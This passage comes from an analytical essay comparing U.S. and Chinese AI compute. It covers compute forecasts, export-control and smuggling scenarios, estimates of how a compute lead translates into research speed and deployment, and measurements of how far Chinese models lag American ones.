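The Chinese figures follow newer work by the AI Futures Project for its AI 2030 scenario. An earlier version of the Europe 2031 forecast lists that group's shares as 87% for the United States and 11% for China in 2026, and 84% and 16% by the end of the decade. Measured by power, the ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute falls from 7.9 to about 5.3. At today's efficiencies, the end-of-decade ratio would be about 13 in operations per second. The two forecasts nearly agree on China's share, but their U.S.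 shares differ by about 15 points because the AI Futures Project places almost all non-Chinese compute in the United States.

AI Futures Project's previous forecast has so far been close for the U.S. share of the world's advanced AI chips but too high for China's. The group estimated that the United States had 75% in 2024 and China 15%, and expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027. At the end of 2026, the United States has about 73% by user and China about 9%. The American lead by user is therefore about eightfold instead of the expected fivefold, although part of the difference may come from how analysts counted in 2024.

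### China's official target

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology plans for 9,800 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. China had 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

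Neither report specifies whether its figures are for 16-bit or 8-bit operations, which changes the conversion to H100-equivalents by a factor of two. An H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so at 16 bits China had about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in June and is aiming for 9.9 million. At 8 bits, it had only 1.1 million in June. The 16-bit reading is probably right, because outside estimates imply roughly 2.5 million for the middle of 2026.

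The target is surprisingly low. China's compute would need to grow about 40% a year to reach it, and at the latest growth rate would get there around the end of 2027. If China had 9.9 million H100-equivalents and the United States had 410 million, the U.S. total would be about 41 times China's, a ratio far above any of Rhodium Group's results. The ministry may have set a minimum that it was sure to reach, or it may expect trouble getting chips once the foreign memory runs out. Either way, the target does not support the strong production path.

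The planned spending is also modest by American standards. China plans to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, or about $112 billion a year at the exchange rate Xinhua uses. Nvidia's data centre business earned roughly that much in a single quarter of 2026, and the Chinese figure isn't limited to AI. The plan does include money for some very large sites. TechNode reports that China has 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and that the ministry wants clusters of 100,000 or more.

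Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering forecast a much higher share for China. He put China's share of global computing capacity at 21% and the U.S. share at 46%, and expected China's share to reach 30% by 2030 (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures give a current U.S.-to-China ratio of 2.2, almost the same as the ratio from SemiAnalysis' count of data centres of every kind, so they probably include ordinary servers.

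These figures clearly don't measure the same thing as the ministry's target. If 9,800 EFLOPS were 30% of the world total in 2030, that total would be about 33 million H100-equivalents, but the world already has about 55 million.

### Money, power, chip lifetimes and changes of policy

All these projections assume that American companies will keep buying chips at a very high rate. The world's stock of AI compute depends on hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which argues that growth beyond the next few years would require an economic transformation. If AI revenue disappointed investors and the United States added only half as much compute in 2029 and 2030 as assumed above, its total would be about a quarter lower. The ratio of 17 would fall to 12.5, and the ratio of 5 to 3.7. A slump could hurt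 Chinese companies too, but state support might protect some of their spending.

Electricity could limit the U.S. total even if investors keep paying. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) reports a forecast of 118 gigawatts for U.S. data centres in an outlook to 2030, and predicts that the United States will keep a substantial lead. The AI Futures Project's numbers imply about 250 gigawatts of AI compute in the United States at the end of the decade. If the total were 118 gigawatts and all of it went to AI, the ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute would be about 6 in operations per second instead of 13, or about 2.5 by power.

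If the United States ran short of power, American companies could install their chips in Europe or the Gulf. That would lower the ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute much more when measured by location than by owner.

China seems to have enough electricity, so its supply of chips is likely to be the tighter limit. Its data centres could use 774 terawatt-hours in 2030, nearly four times as much as now, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). That is an average of 88 gigawatts for data centres of all kinds, while China's 15% share in Europe 2031 comes to about 56 gigawatts in 2031.

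Chip lifetimes have little effect on the projected ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute. Earlier generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress, and in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hoppers. By the end of 2030, every chip installed before 2027 will be at least four years old, but those chips would make up only about 8% of U.S. compute. If both countries retired all of them, the ratio would rise from 17 to 18. If only the United States did, because Chinese companies couldn't spare theirs, it would fall to about 16. Lifetimes would have a larger effect if growth slowed sharply, because old chips would then make up more of the total.

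Policy is the hardest part of these projections to predict. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between its two scenarios, because the administration worries about Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers gain and lose influence. The 2028 presidential election also falls in the middle of the projection period. Suppliers and lenders may stay as cautious as they were in the first weeks of the remote-access rule. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation.

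A half-enforced policy would lose most of the benefit of strict enforcement. If Chinese companies got half of the extra compute that the transactional policy gives them, the ratio of U.S. to Chinese AI compute in 2030 would be about 8 with weak Chinese chip production, compared with 17 under strict enforcement and 5 under the transactional policy. With strong production, the ratio would be just under 4.

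Smuggling alone could have nearly as large an effect. If smugglers took 4% of American chipmakers' output from 2027 to 2030, the share the Institute for Progress assumed for 2026, China would gain about 21 million H100-equivalents. That would almost double its total under strict enforcement with weak production and cut the ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute from 17 to about 9. Rhodium Group treats stopping smuggling and unregulated remote access as a precondition for either policy, but the government has so far struggled to do it.

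## How a compute lead becomes research speed and deployed AI

A country with ten times as many AI chips as its rival gains a bigger advantage in some uses of those chips than in others. Labs use chips to train models, test ideas and serve users, and they can increasingly use them to run AI systems that do research. Deployment grows almost in proportion to compute, while research speed grows more slowly. The size of a country's largest training run depends less on its total compute than on how much of that compute one developer controls.

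### Training runs and experiments

The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* values a tenfold compute lead at one to two years, or between half a model generation and a full one. The conversion depends on growth. If the compute in both countries' largest training runs grows *g*-fold a year, a country with *r* times less compute reaches a given size later by

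$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

A tenfold lead means a delay of one year if *g* is 10 and two years if *g* is 3.2. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which gives 1.9 years, so the upper end of the range looks better supported. Training runs can grow faster than total compute for a while if labs give them a larger share of their chips, which would shorten the delay.

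However, a large national lead in compute doesn't guarantee larger training runs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which put the U.S. share of compute at 77% and China's at 12%, points out that American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A Chinese developer could therefore match an American training run even though China had far fewer chips overall. RAND expects the shortage to limit China in other ways, such as how widely it can deploy AI, how many approaches its researchers can try and how many leading AI companies it can support.

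Researchers can't tell from theory alone which training methods will work, so they run experiments. They usually test an idea on small models and then on larger ones, because methods that help a small model often do little for a big one. A lab with more chips can run more of these tests at once, and the better methods it finds let it get more out of the same chips. CNAS (2025) expects this to create a self-reinforcing cycle that makes the leader harder to catch. The cycle is weaker if rivals can copy the methods.

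### Forethought's estimate of research speed

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimated what the American lead is worth in both research and deployment. The heads of several American AI companies had called for "pacing" AI, which means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that labs use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack argues that the United States can accept slower frontier research because its main advantage is a lead of several years in compute rather than a few months in research.

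| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. compute divided by China's | 9 | Indirect measurement; other recent estimates run from 8 to 15, depending on what they count |
| A leading U.S. lab's compute divided by its Chinese counterpart's | about 3.5 | Indirect measurement, with less evidence |
| Resulting research speed | about 1.9 times | Judgement about how research works |
| Resulting number of AI workers | 9 times | Assumption that both sides' AI is equally capable and efficient |
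| Share of Chinese compute spent on research | one half | Assumption for illustration |
| U.S. advantage in deployment after matching Chinese research | about 17 times | Arithmetic from the first and fifth rows |

The 1.9 is lower than the 3.5 because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so a lab can't run them all at once. A lab with spare chips also moves on to less promising ideas once it has tested the best ones.

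If research speed rises as a constant power of compute, the two figures imply an exponent of

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln 1.9}{\ln 3.5} \approx 0.51$$

This is close to a square root, so a lab needs about four times as much compute to double its research speed. The middle column of the next table applies the exponent to Pilz and Khan's compute ratio of about 10 between the five largest American and Chinese developers, and to the ends of their interval, 6 and 18. These results are extrapolated from a single pair of numbers. The outer columns use other, arbitrarily chosen exponents to show how much the choice affects the results.

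| Compute edge | Speed if α = 0.3 | Speed if α = 0.51 | Speed if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

A tenfold compute lead gives an estimated advantage of 2 to 5 times, depending on the exponent chosen. More accurate chip counts would do little to narrow that range.

Parrack's ratio of 3.5 is also low compared with Pilz and Khan's figures for individual developers. By their figures, OpenAI has about five times as much compute as ByteDance's Seed and 51 times as much as DeepSeek. With an exponent of 0.51, OpenAI's research would be 2.3 times as fast as Seed's and 7.4 times as fast as DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek figure seems too high to take literally, which suggests that a constant exponent works poorly for very large compute ratios, or that small labs offset much of their disadvantage by copying.

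### Researchers, human and artificial

The AI Futures Project modeled how far extra research talent could make up for a lack of compute. In the model, a lab with a thousand times as much talent, where each AI researcher is as productive as the best humans, but the same compute progresses only 25 times faster, because the researchers don't have enough chips to test their ideas. The group doubts that China has two to four times as much talent as the United States, and concludes that even this advantage would make little difference.

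That conclusion doesn't follow from the 25-fold figure. A 25-fold gain from a thousandfold increase in talent implies an exponent of ln 25 ÷ ln 1,000, or about 0.47. Four times as much talent would then make research 4^0.47, or 1.9, times as fast, the same gain that Parrack expects from 3.5 times as much compute. The returns to talent probably fall as a lab adds more of it, in which case the first fourfold increase would make research more than 1.9 times as fast.

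Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives better reasons to doubt that China can win on talent. The United States recruits researchers from all over the world, including China, and access to compute helps attract them. New methods also spread quickly through published papers and researchers who change jobs, so neither country keeps an advantage in ideas for long.

When AI systems do the research, chips provide research labour as well as running experiments. More chips let a lab staffed by people run more experiments with the same staff, while an automated lab can also add researchers. If research speed scales with experiments to the power *a* and with labour to the power *b*, the automated lab's speed grows as compute to the power *a* + *b*.

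Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast seems to cover both AI labour and experiments, since the essay mentions more AI researchers and more parallel experiments. It looks cautious next to the AI Futures Project's model. The estimate implies a combined exponent of 0.51, so if labour alone has an exponent of 0.47, almost nothing is left for experiments, which the group considers the main bottleneck. A 3.5-fold compute edge could therefore make research at a highly automated lab more than 1.9 times as fast. The 1.9 figure may suit today's labs better, because they still depend on people for some of their research.

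### How copying reduces the lead

If an American lab did research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, and neither learned anything from the other, the American lab would gain almost 11 months of Chinese progress every year and soon be years ahead. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated the actual lead at roughly four to eight months.

Much of the difference comes from Chinese developers copying American work. They use methods discovered in the United States and train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American labs stopped improving their models, China would take about a year to catch up. That is longer than the current lead, because China would have no new American progress to learn from.

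These two estimates give a rough check on Parrack's 1.9. If China alone would need 12 months to cover what it now covers in four to eight, its independent speed is between one-third and two-thirds of its current speed. If the gap is also staying about the same, American labs are moving at China's current speed, which is 1.5 to 3 times as fast as China would move alone. Parrack's figure falls within that range, and the extrapolated 3.2 for a tenfold edge is just outside it. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the AI Futures Project's numbers are judgements too. China could also keep learning from existing American models during a halt, so its independent speed may be lower than this calculation suggests.

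If the U.S. had a speed advantage of 1.9, copying would have to supply 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 47%, of Chinese progress to keep the gap constant. An American lab that prevented half of this copying would increase its lead by over five months a year without buying more chips.

Theft could have a larger and more sudden effect, because a country that steals a finished model's parameters can run the model immediately, without repeating any of the research or training. Parrack calls the American lead functionally illusory as long as this is possible, and says frontier labs aren't on track to protect themselves from a state. One of the essay's arguments for pacing is that a slower schedule would give labs time to improve their security. A stolen model would still need chips, though, so theft would do much less to reduce the American lead in deployment.

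### AI at work in the economy and the military

Deployment scales more directly with compute because copies of a trained model can work independently. With twice as many chips, a company that uses AI to check invoices can check about twice as many. Parrack therefore converts the 9-to-1 compute ratio into nine American AI workers for every Chinese one. In a conflict, the United States could field several AI defenders for every AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

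The deployment ratio of 9 compares processing speed. Chinese developers' chips have about 1.6 times as much memory bandwidth relative to their speed as U.S. developers' chips. If that applies to all the chips in both countries, the ratio falls to about 5.6 when measured by memory bandwidth. The ratio also depends on how efficient the models are. If Chinese developers served smaller models that could do the same tasks with half the computation, China would have twice as many AI workers with the same chips.

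Nine times as many AI workers also wouldn't produce nine times the economic value. Users tend to start with the tasks where AI helps them most, so each additional worker adds less. In cyber defence, the number of AI agents might matter less than whether one side has a model that can find flaws the other side's models miss.

Some of the AI running on American chips is Chinese. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Many Chinese developers release their models' parameters for anyone to download, so an American cloud company can run them for customers anywhere. The American company earns the revenue and controls the chips, but the Chinese developer gains users and influence without more compute of its own. Parrack's ratio is therefore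 a better guide to how much AI each country can run than to whose AI the world will use.

A post on Astral Codex Ten questions whether the country with more compute will get more practical use out of AI. It divides the competition into compute, models and applications, and says China is most likely to lead in applications, especially those that involve hardware. China already does better than the United States in many kinds of advanced manufacturing, and its government can more easily override worries about lost jobs. The post describes a Chinese strategy called "fast follow", in which China accepts models one or two years behind and puts them into robots, drones and factories sooner.

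This is a serious objection to treating compute as a measure of economic or military power, but the post offers little evidence that China will succeed. Its account of Chinese strategy comes mostly from personal conversations. The strategy also needs compute, because a country that runs AI in millions of machines has to put chips in them or connect them to data centres. And the strategy works only if models that are a year or two old remain good enough. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, being a year or two behind could matter far more than the number of robots.

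### Matching Chinese research and keeping 17 times as much for deployment

According to Parrack, a ninefold advantage in deployment is something of a minimum, because China can't use the same chips for research and deployment at once. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. China spends half a unit on research, and the United States matches it. The U.S. advantage in what remains is

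$$\frac{9 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 17$$

More generally, if the compute ratio is *R* and China spends a fraction *f* of its compute on research, the deployment ratio is (*R* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*).

| Compute ratio | *f* = 25% | *f* = 50% | *f* = 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Rhodium Group's 2030 result for loose controls and weak Chinese production | 6.3 | 9 | 12 |
| 8.1, Pilz and Khan's estimate by user for the end of 2026 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
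| 9, Parrack's figure | 12 | 17 | 23 |
| 12, if Chinese companies lost all the chips they rent abroad | 16 | 23 | 32 |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the United States uses only as much compute on research in total as China does. American labs compete and keep many of their methods secret, so one lab's research doesn't fully substitute for another's. Parrack writes that each American frontier lab could match Chinese research with a small fraction of its own compute. If three labs each used half a unit of compute on research, the deployment ratio would be 15, and if five did, it would be 13.

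Half a unit, or half of all the compute available to Chinese companies, isn't a small fraction of any one lab's compute either. Pilz and Khan estimate that it is about 1 million B300-equivalents, or 56% of what OpenAI has. The claim makes more sense when comparing one Chinese lab with one American lab. If the Chinese lab spends half its compute on research and the American lab has 3.5 times as much compute in total, the American lab can match that research with one-seventh of its compute.

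The 64% column in the table comes from an example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute. The example lab uses 64% of its compute for research that improves AI capabilities and 19% for serving customers. Most of the rest goes to safeguards and other research or sits idle. The figures are hypothetical, but OpenAI did use most of its compute for research in 2024.

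In a second example, the lab cuts capabilities research to 19% and raises customer service to 51%. If an American lab had 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese lab and made this change while the Chinese lab kept the first split, the two would compare as follows, in units of the Chinese lab's total compute:

- **Capabilities research:** 3.5 × 0.19, or 0.67, for the American lab and 0.64 for the Chinese one.
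- **Serving customers:** 3.5 × 0.51, or 1.79, for the American lab and 0.19 for the Chinese one, a ratio of 9.4.

The American lab would thus give up its entire advantage in research compute and have more than nine times as much compute for customers as the Chinese lab, compared with 3.5 times if both labs used the first split. This supports Parrack's point that the United States loses little in deployed AI by pacing, but a cut this deep would leave no margin over the Chinese lab in research. Parrack suggests a milder option, in which the United States spends twice as much on research as China. In the national calculation, this lowers the deployment ratio only from 17 to 16. With an exponent of 0.51, it would keep American research 1.4 times as fast as China's.

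Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe.

### If China pooled its compute

The ratio of two countries' compute is a poor guide to their relative research speed if one spreads its chips across many companies and the other concentrates them. The AI Futures Project estimates that China had 15% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, a fifth of the American share. But Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had only about 15%. OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

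In the group's scenario, China starts to combine its chips in 2026 and puts 10 percentage points of its 15% share of global compute into a single national project. American compute stays divided among companies, though the leading company's share grows to between 15% and 20% of the global total. The United States has five times as much compute as China, but its largest project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.51, the American project would do research only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one.

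Pooling looks even more effective in Pilz and Khan's estimates for the end of 2026, although the national ratio has risen to about 8. A project with two-thirds of Chinese companies' compute would have 1.34 million B300-equivalents, compared with 1.8 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Each American company would have 1.3 times the project's compute and do research 1.2 times as fast. If China could pool everything its companies use, including chips they rent abroad, the project would have about 12% more compute than OpenAI. American developers would be weaker than in the AI Futures Project's scenario because OpenAI and Anthropic each have only about 8% of world compute.

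Pooling on that scale would be very disruptive for China. About a third of its companies' compute is in foreign data centres, where the U.S. government can put pressure on the owners, so a project with two-thirds of the total would need practically every AI chip inside the country. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have to rent chips for their domestic services or shut many of those services down. The project would also have to combine Huawei's chips with several kinds of Nvidia chips in scattered data centres. That mix might work for many separate experiments, but using it for a single training run would be much harder.

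Parrack argues that even if China matched the United States in research, the United States could still deploy about nine times as much AI. Pooling compute for research would widen that advantage. If China put two-thirds of its compute into one research project and the United States put in the same amount, the United States would have about 25 times as much compute left for deployment ((9 − 0.67) ÷ 0.33). China would have to choose between competing in research and competing in deployment. This argument is good if AI capabilities advance gradually, but weaker if the first project to reach some level of capability gains a decisive advantage, since China might accept very little deployment for a year or two to get there first.

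The United States could also pool its compute, and its three largest developers together would have far more than China could assemble. The AI Futures Project assumes that they don't combine their compute, and notes that its other assumptions, such as weak enforcement of export controls and rapid Chinese centralisation, also favour China.

### How much compute is enough to compete

Harithas makes the pooling argument in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He argues that compute should be the main measure of technological competition between the United States and China. In his view, export controls are meant to influence who develops advanced AI, so analysts miss what matters when they judge the controls by individual chip designs or factory milestones.

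Harithas's estimate shows how much the measured U.S. lead depends on the choice of unit. He forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1. Epoch AI's later count of chips by owner, which adjusts for processing speed, gives a ratio of about 15. Harithas acknowledges that American chips are faster, but adjusting for speed makes a very large difference. His Chinese total includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's processing speed.

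Harithas then argues that national totals aren't decisive, because China only needs enough concentrated compute for one of its labs to match the leading American ones. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which a country doesn't need as many weapons as its rival. When he wrote, the largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips, and he thought China could match them and possibly keep up as they grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. China had also launched the National Unified Computing Power Network in 2022 to pool computing power across the country, much like an electrical grid.

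He expects that building clusters from smuggled chips, cut-down chips and domestically made chips will eventually fail. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train, but a frontier model in 2030 could take millions. A country relying on these sources might get the first half-million and then run out.

Events have already moved some way towards that limit. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. To match it at home, China would have to put more than a third of its domestic AI compute into one site. It could do this as a national priority, but it couldn't build a second and third such site while also serving its users. This matters only if training runs keep growing as Harithas expects. He notes that China has a strong incentive to look for methods that need less compute and might hide a breakthrough, so the United States could learn of one a year or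 two late.

### What Anthropic expects a lead to bring by 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible outcomes of the competition. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs it discusses, and it would gain commercially if Washington adopted the policies it recommends, which would limit those labs' access to chips and to Anthropic's models. The paper is advocacy, and its scenarios are illustrations rather than the output of a quantitative model.

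The first scenario assumes that Washington closes gaps in its chip controls, limits distillation and promotes American AI abroad. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China doesn't get comparable ones until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects such a lead to help the United States in several ways:

- Companies and governments would have time to fix security flaws before China had AI that could exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.
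- American AI would be the standard choice in most of the world, which would bring in revenue and allies.
- American companies would face less pressure to rush releases, and Washington would have more influence in talks with Beijing about AI safety.

Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but Parrack's figure can be used to test the range. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need a year to close the U.S. lead on its own. If American research is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research and China can copy nothing, that lead would take about 13 months to grow to two years. Over two years, it could grow as large even if copying continued at a little under half its present rate. The upper end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, but only if the United States can prevent most copying. Limits on distillation wouldn't stop Chinese researchers from reading published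 papers or working out methods from released products.

In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps in its export controls open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028. China adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States, which more than makes up for its slightly weaker models. Because Chinese companies can meet domestic demand with American chips they buy, smuggle or rent, Huawei can export its own. Huawei and Alibaba then build data centres across poorer countries to run cheap Chinese models.

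Much of Astral Codex Ten's point about applications holds in this scenario. Anthropic calls model intelligence the most important of four fronts, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience, but it accepts that China could win on adoption with weaker models. Compute determines how much AI a country can run, but adoption also depends on how quickly hospitals, factories and armies change their work to use it. Compute doesn't determine that speed, and neither Anthropic nor Parrack estimates it.

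## Whether Chinese models lag as far as the compute gap suggests

Since 2023, the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The compute gap alone would suggest a much longer lag. The five largest American developers have about ten times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, and at recent growth rates a tenfold gap in the size of training runs means a 23-month lag. In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that American labs led by six to nine months and that the United States had roughly seven times China's compute, which would mean a 20-month lag.

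### How analysts measure the lag

Epoch AI rates models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A statistical model estimates how capable an AI model must be to score 50% on each benchmark and how sharply scores rise with capability. It then gives each AI model the rating that best predicts its results, so the models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks.

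By Epoch AI's measure, the best Chinese models have lagged the best American ones by 4 to 14 months. The lag on a given day is the time since the best American model was rated no higher than the best Chinese model is that day, with ratings within one point treated as equal. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was more than eight months. The ratings are uncertain. The range for o3, 144.5 to 148.8, falls within the range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models, which was 139.8 to 153.2.

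The date of the comparison also matters, because a model's lag grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model replaces it. The Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary rating of 155.5 for it, between the ratings of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. By the time Wang's article appeared, the one with the closer rating, GPT-5.3-Codex, was about nine months old. The July and November estimates are therefore compatible even if neither country's models had changed in between.

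On another index, from Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was only about 1.5 months behind. That index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and multi-step agent tasks. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 tested cyber skills or the handling of very long texts. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

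A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean that China is catching up. At the end of 2025, the leading American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had a rating of 154.0, about nine points above the best Chinese models. In the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by eight points on average, but only four months. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so the two comparisons cover similar groups. The gap in ratings hardly changed while the lag in months roughly halved, probably because American models were improving faster.

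Some reports give the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores instead:

- Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index.
- ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.
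- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October.

These percentages can't be converted into months of lag. When the leading models approach the maximum score on a test, the gap in scores shrinks even if the weaker model is just as far behind on harder work.

All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had access to its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies presumably hold models back before release too, so only the difference between the two delays affects the lag. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the lag.

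Projecting forward gives a longer lag. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' ratings and found that they would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after that model was announced. Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu) have been improving faster than the national trend, and at their own rates they would reach that level a little under nine months after the announcement.

### What the government tests of Kimi K3 found

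The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but only on cyberattacks. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June model, scored 24%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

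In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire interpreted the assessment's results to mean that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities, though the text of the assessment doesn't give a lag in months. McGuire put China's overall lag at six to eight months.

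Before Kimi K3 came out, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It measured the lag by matching each open model to the older closed model that performed most like it. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

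The institute warned that this result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. If Kimi K3 is six months behind, it performs like an American model from January, before that improvement. China could take either more or less than six months to repeat the improvement.

The joint assessment is also preliminary. It bases Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, while other models' ratings draw on more tests. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the public would get less help from those models than the results suggest.

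### Efficient methods and the advantage of following

Chinese labs have found ways to do more with each chip. Language models use a mechanism called attention to compare each piece of text with the others, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, says Chinese labs reduced the complexity of these calculations about tenfold by concentrating on the most relevant pieces (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Burke thinks they looked for such methods because they had fewer chips.

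Efficient methods shorten the lag only if they help Chinese labs more than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they do. American labs can copy Chinese methods too, especially when Chinese companies release their models openly. Labs with more compute can also test more ideas. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important ones, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. However, a lab with small training runs can more easily try riskier methods, because it loses less when a run fails.

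Ideas also spread from American labs to Chinese ones. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other labs built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, working from limited public information.

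A follower needs less compute than the leader because the leader has already shown which approach works, so the follower can skip many of the experiments that failed. This advantage shrinks as the follower catches up. That fits the record since 2023: Chinese models have stayed fairly close, but American companies have made every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index.

Shared ideas could roughly halve China's lag. It is 23 months if only bigger training runs make models better. If better methods also triple what labs get out of each unit of compute every year, and Chinese labs learn these methods immediately, the effective compute behind the best American models grows about tenfold a year (3.3 × 3). A tenfold compute gap then means a lag of 12 months.

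The tripling is only an assumption, and copying takes time. Epoch AI notes that a lab that fully understands a new method might still need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research.

Compute doesn't fully determine which model is best. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI used over seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 got a lower rating. In July 2026, Google's models were behind Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index, even though Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

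### Training on American models' answers

Chinese companies can also save compute through distillation. In September 2026, the FBI and two other U.S. agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of buying bulk subscriptions to American models to distill them. Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless".

McGuire notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes much like Fable 5. The self-identification is weak evidence, because plenty of text by and about Claude is available online. The similar style is somewhat better evidence, but it doesn't show how much Moonshot gained.

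The best evidence on the size of the gain comes from tests in which researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI compares their results on GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
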